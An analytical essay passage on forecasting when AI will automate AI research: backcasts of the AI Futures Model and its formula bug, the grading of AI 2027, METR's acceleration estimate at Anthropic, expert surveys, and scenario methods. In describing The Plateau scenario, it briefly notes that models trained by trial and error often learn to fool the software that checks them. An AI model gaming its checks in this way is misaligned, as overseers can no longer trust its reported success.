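The project then tested the intended formula. Before looking at the backcast, it collected six people's estimates of how much past models had sped up research, including Lifland's, Kokotajlo's and Jurkovic's. It set the speedup at 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the 15-minute horizon, and ran the formula backwards from there. The results seemed to be within the estimates' uncertainty, though they did not match exactly. The test was easy to pass because the formula could only give past values between 1 and 1.09, and nobody thought that earlier models had helped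 much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No measurements existed, so the estimates were guesses by people who had worked on the forecast or with its authors.

The correction left a smaller error. The 1.1 multiplier compares the pace of research in 2025 with the pace without AI, but the simulation applied it to the 2024 pace, which already included some help from AI. The project estimates that help at 3 to 8%, so the speedup relative to 2024 should have been about 2 to 7% instead of 10%. Fixing this would lengthen the wait by only a few per cent.

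### Time horizons before and after the correction

Titotal also ran the time horizons backwards, using Jurkovic's median inputs. The superexponential curve did not match METR's data at all, and the exponential curve was closer but not a strong fit. The AI Futures Project repeated this with Lifland's inputs, added typical trajectories from the full simulation, and reached much the same conclusion, although its exponential curve looked better than titotal's.

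The project noticed that this was the wrong way round. An exponential that doubles every 4.5 months should fit the past badly, because METR's long-run doubling time is seven months. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted much better. The exponential's fit got worse for the three earliest models and better from 2024 onwards.

Working backwards from March 2025 with Lifland's median inputs shows the same pattern in the 80% horizons:

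| | GPT-3 (mid-2020) | GPT-3.5 (early 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measurement | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Exponential, published | 0.8 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Exponential, corrected | 0.1 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Superexponential, published | 13 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Superexponential, corrected | 4 seconds | 18 seconds |

The published exponential did well because two errors cancelled out. In mid-2020 the faulty formula gives an overall pace of 0.66, so a doubling that needs 4.5 months of progress takes 6.8 months of real time, almost exactly METR's long-run figure. The superexponential curve already had longer doublings in the past, and the bug stretched them further, so it gave early models horizons that were much too long.

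Checking only the exponential curve would have reassured people about a model with a serious bug. The corrected superexponential fit also does little to vindicate the model. The AI Futures Project attributes that fit largely to luck, because nobody ran a backcast before publishing the model. The project writes that they would have noticed and fixed the bug if they had.

### How much weight the past can bear

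The project considers backcasts useful but thinks they should constrain a forecast only loosely. METR's series has few data points, they are noisy, and they come from three task sets that have different properties and were timed by different people. METR built one of these sets, which contains very short tasks, to measure models from before 2023. The project gives less weight to GPT-3.5 and much less to anything earlier, because it doubts that GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of two seconds in any meaningful sense. Trends can also change. If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, an exponential based on the recent pace should be expected to fit older models poorly.

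Lifland was still undecided in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. His belief that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially hardly depends on past data, so choosing the size of the effect to fit that data felt a bit like cheating to him. He still gives the fit some weight because it is better to match the past than not.

The shortage of data is a good reason to be lenient about the horizon curves, but not about the speedup backcast. Even without measurements, it was clear that AI could not have more than halved the speed of research before researchers used it. The AI Futures Project accepts that the speedup backcast matters more, because the project had no reason to expect a break in that trend.

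Discounting the oldest models does not favour the project's preferred curve. In the table, the corrected exponential misses GPT-3 by a factor of about 16, while the corrected superexponential curve misses it by a factor of two. Leaving out the early models therefore removes the exponential's worst misses, and with them the superexponential curve's main advantage. This is consistent with the project's view that METR's data is not strong evidence for or against superexponential growth.

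The argument that trends can change needs more care, because it could excuse any bad fit. It is more convincing when the forecaster gives a date and a cause for the change, such as companies training models to act as agents from 2024. The backcast then has to fit the data from that date onwards. A forecaster who thinks trends can break unexpectedly should also allow for future breaks, but no draw in the April 2025 model changed its growth rule partway.

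Even a few noisy data points can rule out extreme parameter values, such as the doubling difficulty growth factor of 0.7 that Lifland rejected. With a present doubling time of 4.5 months and no research speedup, that value gives GPT-3 a horizon of about 43 seconds, over twenty times METR's figure. It is even further from the project's view that GPT-3's horizon was close to zero.

### Effects too small to see in the past

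The corrected April 2025 model passed its backcasts reasonably well but still had two other faults. The AI Futures Project compared the April and December 2025 models and found that the bug explained only half of the difference in how much AI speeds up research before a Superhuman Coder arrives. The other half came from the interpolation that Lifland had intended, which was more optimistic than the new model. The old model also ignored diminishing returns to software research. Together, the lower speedups and the diminishing returns delayed the Superhuman Coder by about two years in the median case.

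Past data could hardly have revealed either fault, because while AI adds only a few per cent to the pace of research, the later growth of the speedup and the rate at which extra research effort runs into diminishing returns make almost no difference. The new model's simulation starts in 2012, and its developers used backcasts while choosing its equations and inputs. This should catch mistakes like the interpolation bug, but it also makes the model's fit to the past weaker evidence that the model is right.

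Thomas Kwa gave a similar reason for not backtesting the eight-parameter model in his note for METR. He wanted to test it on data from before 2026, but the main effect in the model is the automation of AI research, and very little research was automated before 2025. In his equations, automating 25 to 50% of research tasks raises research output by only 6 to 16% at the middle of his ranges. Since estimates of algorithmic progress are, by his account, highly uncertain, an effect of that size would be hard to detect even in January 2026, let alone in 2022.

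A partial test might still be possible, because the model also implies how much AI could automate in earlier years. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year. With the fastest automation in Kwa's range, the share would have been 10% in January 2025 and 0.4% in January 2023. With the slowest, it would have been 25% and 9%. If automation really was minimal before 2025, the slow values, which give the latest dates, look doubtful. To check this properly, someone would have to test older models on a representative sample of research tasks.

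Better data about the past would still leave some forecasts far apart, because curves that agree about the past can diverge afterwards, as the two that titotal fitted to METR's horizons do. The research speedup is even harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project also tried drawing its curve through two estimates of the speedup, 1.0008 for GPT-3 and 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and extending it forwards. If the part that AI adds grows at a steady rate, the speedup reaches about 14 after another 60 months. Had the estimate for GPT-3 been 1.0016, it would reach only about 7, and no experiment in 2020 could have distinguished a speedup of 0.08% from one of 0.16%.

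## Comparing forecasts with what happened next

Backcasts could not show how quickly AI's contribution to AI research would grow, because that contribution was too small to measure until 2025, but later data can. The AI 2027 team has graded its scenario against events since publication, and in November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one leading company. By then the scenario looked too fast on most of its numbers, but it looked too slow on the research speedup.

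### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 attaches dates to many of its numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 by giving each a *pace-of-progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity is moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall figure at about 0.65. By July, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised it to about 0.75.

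The single figure covers very different results:

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Growth in computing power | rapid | mostly on pace, with doubts about the largest training run |
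| AI's speedup of software research | rising through 2025 | behind |

The speedup fell behind mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was similar to their original estimate for the scenario's starting point. A grade can therefore drop because the forecasters have revised their estimate of an earlier period.

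Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade for time horizons depended on which line they used as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory chosen from the April 2025 model to match the scenario's speed. But the graph they had originally shared contained an error, and the same data gave a ratio of 0.66 when compared with the line on that graph. To their credit, they reported both numbers, when reporting only one could have made the grade look better or worse.

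### How averaging changes the grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The two authors preferred the lower figures.

Suppose a scenario makes eight predictions about computing power, all exactly on pace, and one about how much AI helps researchers, which is moving at 0.2 times the predicted pace. The mean of the nine predictions is 0.91, the median is 1, and the mean of the two categories is 0.6. The eight predictions about computing power are nearly the same prediction, so counting them separately exaggerates how much the forecaster got right. Averaging by category reduces this problem, but it also gives a company's valuation as much weight as AI's help with research, which matters far more for the date of an Automated Coder.

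The choice affects the dates. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025 and depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Stretching the time since publication by each multiplier gives:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
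| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The highest and lowest averages come from the same predictions and outcomes, but their dates for the automation of coding are eleven months apart. Lifland and Kokotajlo also thought that simple stretching was too optimistic, because growth in computing power and staff would slow. They used the AI Futures Model to account for this slowdown, which moved the period at 65% to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

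On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The 17% is probably a pace multiplier, which would mean it describes how quickly uplift had risen rather than how large it was. One of the graders replied that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is a better sign of practical usefulness than a benchmark score, but it does not measure how much AI helps with AI research, so the reply answers only part of the objection.

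The multiplier itself contains a single-path assumption. Using it to predict dates assumes that events will follow the scenario's course and that only their speed is uncertain. If some quantities run ahead of the scenario while others lag behind, events are following a different course, which no single multiplier can describe.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's descriptions separately and found most of them on pace. AI 2027 predicted agents that could order food or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet but would struggle to attract many users. The graders thought OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, fitted this description. AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs. The graders did not think this was especially common, but they gave credit for the spirit of the prediction because people were using agents more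 autonomously. These judgements are reasonable, but graders have much more discretion when they assess a description than when they assess a number.

### Milestones written down in advance

Forecasters can reduce that room by writing down beforehand what each view implies. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did this in late 2025 for Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Redwood worked some out by compressing the AI 2027 timeline to 60% of its length. If Anthropic was right, AI should be making research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September. By December it should be able to do all or nearly all research engineering.

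The essay gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It forecast a speedup of around 2x for research engineering by early 2027. METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and the essay argued that this was far too short for powerful AI to be close. It also argued that AI could speed up engineering a good deal before this much affected the overall pace of progress.

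Some of the 2026 evidence is closer to the compressed timeline than to the essay's expectation. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours in February, though the interval was very wide. In July, Kwa (2026) analyzed Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed, and AI-written code may well take more lines to do the same thing.

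Kwa's figure is about individual researchers, while the essay's warning was about the link between faster researchers and faster progress. If that link is weak, engineers could work three times as fast and AI could still improve at almost the old rate. Testing this requires measuring overall progress.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its historical rate (March 2024 to October 2025) on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

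METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, measures of algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and data on how much code its teams produced. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

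The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of the new information came from models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its model Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

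Forecasters without access to those models had much weaker evidence. Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend for the 50% horizon, but well within the error bars, and on or slightly below the trend for the 80% horizon. Anthropic's Mythos looked like a bigger jump. Its benchmark scores suggested an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months, but one model is not enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change of pace.

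The 1.9 estimate also depends on how the scores are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, in which case the acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, competitors' models may be more tuned to benchmarks than Anthropic's, which would inflate their scores and make the Anthropic-only estimate more trustworthy.

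METR also listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. It might overestimate the acceleration because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It might underestimate the acceleration because some growth rates had increased again very recently, or because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

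Readers cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster.

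The redactions weaken the evidence, but they don't clearly bias it in either direction. METR's staff had expected diminishing returns to prevent any great acceleration, but they mostly changed their minds after seeing the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. Their conclusion is more persuasive than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it. However, they did not all agree, and they found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

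### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought other causes played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but were hard to interpret. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

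Even if training compute is ruled out, there are possible explanations other than AI assistance, such as a better training method or better data. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on its index to April 2024, and links it roughly to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. That acceleration was almost as large as the one at Anthropic, but AI was adding only a few per cent to the pace of research at the time. The size of an acceleration is therefore poor evidence of its cause. The 80% figure also depends on METR's reading of the internal data, most of which is redacted.

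Lifland and colleagues combined the doubling and the 80% and concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to what simple arithmetic gives. If the overall pace is A times the historical rate and AI is responsible for a share s of the increase, then

AI-driven pace = 1 + s × (A − 1)

Using METR's AECI estimate of 1.9 for A and 0.8 for s gives 1.72. Other values within METR's uncertainty give very different results:

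| Overall pace | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the newsletter writer thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The table's top row fits that expectation, and the second row nearly does. Anyone who accepts the estimate that includes all companies' models therefore has little reason to be surprised.

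At face value, the speedup of 1.7 was a large surprise. It put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and even the most aggressive August forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given it less than a 4% chance.

Thezvi was not surprised, and argued that anyone who was must have made a mistake earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for some time, and Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The argument has some merit, but outsiders had good reason to discount a company's statements about its own products until somebody checked them.

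### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues left the AI Futures Model and its input distributions unchanged, but discarded every simulation run that did not reproduce METR's new result. In the remaining runs, the median date for reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months after they published.

Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data because each run combines inputs that the forecasters considered possible, and the runs that fit the new observation show which combinations now look more likely. It also handles interactions between inputs well, since no one has to decide which input to change. But this filter kept very few runs. By Kokotajlo's distribution, fewer than 400 in 10,000 would have reached 1.7 by November, so the median comes from the combinations of inputs that the forecasters had thought about least.

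They then added an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the median date later, even though it was a second sign of acceleration. Between May and November, AI's contribution (the factor minus 1) rose from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In a typical run that matched only the November estimate, it grew even faster. For example, in a run where the factor went from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November, AI's contribution would have doubled about every two months. Runs this steep reach a SAR very soon, and the May estimate removed many of them.

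This shows how much the February date depended on a single observation. Because the model had only one point to match, its slope came from its assumptions. The second point provided some evidence about the slope, though both points are uncertain and a small error in the first changes the result. If the May figure had been 1.3, the part that AI adds would have doubled about every five months.

The filter also treated 1.7 as an exact measurement by METR. One can instead combine the estimate with the model's earlier forecast. Suppose a model's median for November was 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives a best estimate of about 1.4. That calculation relies fully on the model, which would be unwise just after a result to which the model gave such a low probability. Someone who suspects the model is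 wrong has reason to choose an estimate closer to 1.7, but then has less reason to trust the model's later forecasts.

Filtering cannot add a course of events that no run contains. The driver in the earlier example predicts her arrival by simulating trips at every constant speed from 80 to 120 kilometres an hour. If a police escort takes her through the first town and she reaches the halfway point early, only the simulated trips at nearly 120 match, and in all of them she drives the second half just as fast. If Anthropic's gain came partly from a training method that it can introduce only once, the filtered runs are wrong in the same way, because progress in them continues at the faster pace.

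### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with several methods that have fewer moving parts:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November figure only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
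| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software-driven takeoff | sometime in 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI helps, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The research taste method is a reduced version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI keeps getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments at its recent pace, with no further acceleration. It gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The filtered model gives an earlier date because progress continues to accelerate and because its runs usually start from better research taste. In the median run, AI already matched a median human researcher in September 2026.

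The method based on the Epoch index extends a recent trend in which each extra point has multiplied AI's research speedup by a larger factor than the point before. It gives a date of December 2027 if employees' reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. Davidson's model forecasts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

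The extrapolations of research taste, employees' reports and automation levels leave out any further speedup from automation, which should make their dates too late. They also assume that a period of unusually fast progress at one company will continue, which could make their dates too early. The range from February 2027 to mid-2028 reflects the November evidence better than any single date, but it too leaves out the possibility that the acceleration fades.

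### Why the model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in both the model's inputs and its equations. One of the leading possible causes they identified concerns coding when AI is close to becoming an Automated Coder. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

The size of the gap gives some idea of where to look. In August, Kokotajlo's median for present coding uplift was 2, in line with Kwa's reading of the code data. To see how uplift turns into overall progress, assume that half of progress comes from algorithms, and use the exponents for labour from Kwa's eight-parameter model:

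| Labour uplift | Overall pace, middle exponent (0.21) | Overall pace, highest exponent (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 1.34 | 1.69 |

Doubling labour falls far short of a 1.7-fold pace. Only a twelvefold uplift with the highest exponent comes close, and Anthropic's employees reported that uplift in polls that METR considered very weak evidence. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold pace is much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

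So at least one of the usual assumptions is probably wrong. Researchers might be getting far more help from AI than forecasters believed in August. Extra labour might be worth more than the exponents imply, perhaps because it lets teams design smaller experiments and waste fewer chips. AI might also be improving research taste, which in the AI Futures Model raises the output of every experiment and is not subject to the same limit. The filtered runs rely on this last explanation, which researchers can test directly by giving AI systems and people the same choice of experiments.

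Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is more consistent with AI being unexpectedly helpful than with AI already replacing researchers. The model may also have been roughly right, if METR's figure is too high or AI deserves less than 80% of the credit.

### When fixing errors makes a forecast worse

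Titotal and others found faults in the April 2025 model, such as the bug in the research speedup and the missing diminishing returns. These faults mostly made its dates too early. The AI Futures Project corrected them, but by METR's estimate, the new model was too slow.

The faulty formula would have come closer to METR's estimate, which was for October 2026. With Lifland's April 2025 medians and a Superhuman Coder that requires 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, the overall pace reaches 1.7 after about 17 months under the faulty formula, in the late summer of 2026. Under the formula Lifland intended, it takes 30 months, until September 2027.

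The bug was still an error, since the same formula gave absurd speeds for the past. The April model probably also contained an error in the other direction, such as too small a benefit from each improvement in AI, which the bug partly offset. Removing one of two errors that partly cancel makes a forecast worse, even though the correction is right. A forecaster who fixes a mistake should therefore move the date as far as the correction implies, but should not become more confident just because they have answered their critics.

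Titotal showed that the equations did not support the dates, and that curves consistent with the data put the milestone anywhere from a year away to never. This supports a wider forecast but doesn't imply a later median. One fast measurement also doesn't mean that the original date was right. AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was ahead of the scenario in November 2026, but progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions as a whole was at about 75% of the expected pace in July.

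Repeating METR's assessment in May 2027 could help distinguish between the main explanations. If the part that AI adds keeps doubling every 3.3 months, overall progress by then should be about 3.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. If a one-time improvement produced most of the gain, progress should still be near 1.7 times as fast, or less.

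## Expert disagreement, and scenarios that leave the expected path

Most of the forecasts compared so far come from a few dozen people who read one another's work and often borrow one another's numbers. Katja Grace and her colleagues instead surveyed thousands of researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. They ran the survey in 2023 and published it in a journal in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues report its medians. The respondents answered before the first reasoning models were released and before METR had published any time horizons, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI researchers think now. It is more useful as evidence of how much a forecast can depend on the question.

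The survey asked about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its median date was 2047. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and its median was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the first milestone should more or less imply the second, yet the medians are 69 years apart. For both milestones, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' explanation that the gap exists because full automation also requires economic deployment.

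The gap is more than three times as large as the 21-year shift in the AI Futures Model, where changing d moved the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The two wordings probably bring different examples to mind. Someone asked about tasks may picture writing code or translating a letter, while someone asked about occupations may picture a surgeon or a plumber. In both cases, the respondent makes an assumption about which abilities will come last without having to state it.

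Forecasts for the same milestone can also change with the wording of the question. The survey asked some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years. When a question asks about the next 50 years, people who are unsure may assume that 50 years is a sensible period to consider and answer accordingly.

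The change between surveys is better evidence than the forecast dates themselves. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the median for full automation was 48 years earlier. The questions had not changed, so their wording cannot explain the shift.

Forecasting models have the same problem with definitions. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, using the middle of his ranges and the starting growth rates, raising the milestone from 95% to 99% of research tasks adds nearly two years, and raising it to 99.9% adds another two and a half. Some of the last tasks may need a person for legal reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities.

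### The case for a broad range

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats disagreement between experts as evidence of how uncertain everyone should be. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see things more clearly, although they do about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

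Ord adds that many experts already have broad ranges, which a single date doesn't show. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

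One can object that the experts are not really peers. If one forecaster has studied the models closely and another hasn't, their disagreement is a weak reason to meet halfway. But the people who know the models best also disagree. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead work together on the AI Futures Model, and their all-things-considered forecasts for an Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* were:

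| | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's interval is 13 times as long as Kokotajlo's. Sarma and colleagues describe a more general version of this pattern, in which people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

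A stronger counterargument is that even if the range is broad, it shouldn't much change what people do. Early arrival is probably more dangerous, and fewer preparations will be in place. The near future also resembles the present, so plans for it are more likely to fit. Work aimed at early dates often remains useful if AI arrives late, whereas a project that takes ten years is no use if AI arrives in three. So someone could share Ord's distribution and still plan mostly for its first few years. Ord agrees that governments should hedge against early arrival, but thinks that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging. He points out that slow projects can have enormous benefits. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he estimates a four in five chance that transformative AI will take longer than that.

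This counterargument is about priorities and does not refute Ord's case for uncertainty. But a forecast with a broad range can still assume a single path, for instance if the forecaster accounts for critics only by widening the interval for the doubling time. In Ord's account, later dates also mean a different world. By 2035, he writes, China may have invaded Taiwan or built its own chip industry, and a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies. A forecaster who takes such events seriously has to work out how each would affect AI progress.

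### Five scenarios from 25 parameters

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios for policymakers. In The Plateau, progress stalls. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident leads to slower and more controlled development. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for military advantage. In Take-off, AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

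The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI. It narrowed them to nine by looking for factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible, then turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and a clear front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

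Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by examining pairs and triplets of answers. For instance, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 sets. This rule contains an assumption about the path, because governments might start racing when they expect automated research, long before anyone achieves it.

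The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and sent drafts to 20 outside experts. In the first draft, the arms race always led to acute conflict, but reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published scenario has both endings. The scenarios are less independent of the forecasting models than they look, because the experts included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Tom Davidson, and the team took some of its limits on computing power from AI 2027.

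### A plateau with an explanation

The Plateau is the most useful of the five for testing those models, nearly all of which assume that enough effective compute will produce the ability in question. In this scenario, companies keep training larger models for a while but gain little from it, because they have already used the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial data turns out to be expensive and ineffective.

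Companies then train models by trial and error, using software that checks whether each attempt succeeded. This works for mathematics and coding, but every new field needs its own checking software, and the models often learn to fool it. AI systems can write this software too, but their versions are even easier to fool. The Plateau offers a possible cause for the previously unexplained ceiling in Titotal's last-gasp curve.

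The plateau scenario then branches on the result of a single experiment. In 2027 the leading company builds an agent using five times as much computing power as anyone has used on a public model. In one ending the agent is only slightly more reliable, and investors pull out. In the other the agent works and the plateau ends abruptly. Competitors copy the method within months, and criminals use a freely available version for a wave of cyberattacks.

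Events have not followed the early chapters of Özcan and colleagues' scenario, in which investment dries up and progress flattens by late 2026. Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated in the same month that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. This is evidence against a data shortage severe enough to stop progress in 2026, but much weaker evidence against one that begins in 2029.

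The scenario also combines too many problems to isolate the effect of any one. Data runs short while a trade war raises the cost of data centres, America heads for recession and agents fail to generalise. The team considered a data shortage, an economic crisis, a chip shortage and a disruption of supplies from Taiwan as separate parameters, but left them out of the final nine because they act through other factors, such as whether AI research becomes automated. Leaving them out was a sensible way to keep the document short enough for officials to read, but somebody testing a forecast would want to vary these events one at a time.

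### Adding interruptions to a forecast

A forecast can represent some interruptions just by changing its numbers. In the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the computing power of the largest training run at first grows 2.5-fold a year in The Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The growth rate then falls each year, to 0.7 of its previous value in The Plateau and 0.9 in Take-off, because of limits on electricity, chips, data and communication between data centres.

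The second assumption matters more than the first. The largest run of 2024 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI thought 10²⁹ would be feasible by 2030, an increase of about 220-fold. That increase takes just under six years at a steady 2.5-fold a year, and a little over four at 3.5-fold. If the growth rate also falls, Take-off needs about five years and The Plateau never reaches 10²⁹. Growth that keeps shrinking by 30% a year adds up to a finite total, in this case less than 220-fold, just as doubling times that keep shrinking by 10% add up to a finite wait. A forecast that varies only the initial growth rate would leave out the possibility of never reaching 10²⁹.

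A shortage of data or a plateau requires a change to the equations. Kwa's model has terms for labour, computing power and software, but none for data, so its user could imitate a shortage only by slowing something else. Published forecasts differ in which interruptions they contain:

| Interruption | Forecast with it | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of computing power and research staff | AI Futures Model | Three-input uplift model |
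| Shortage of data | The Plateau | Kwa's eight-parameter model |
| Plateau in ability | Titotal's last-gasp curve | Time-horizon extension of April 2025 |
| Deliberate slowdown | Diplomacy | AI Futures forecasts of August 2026 |

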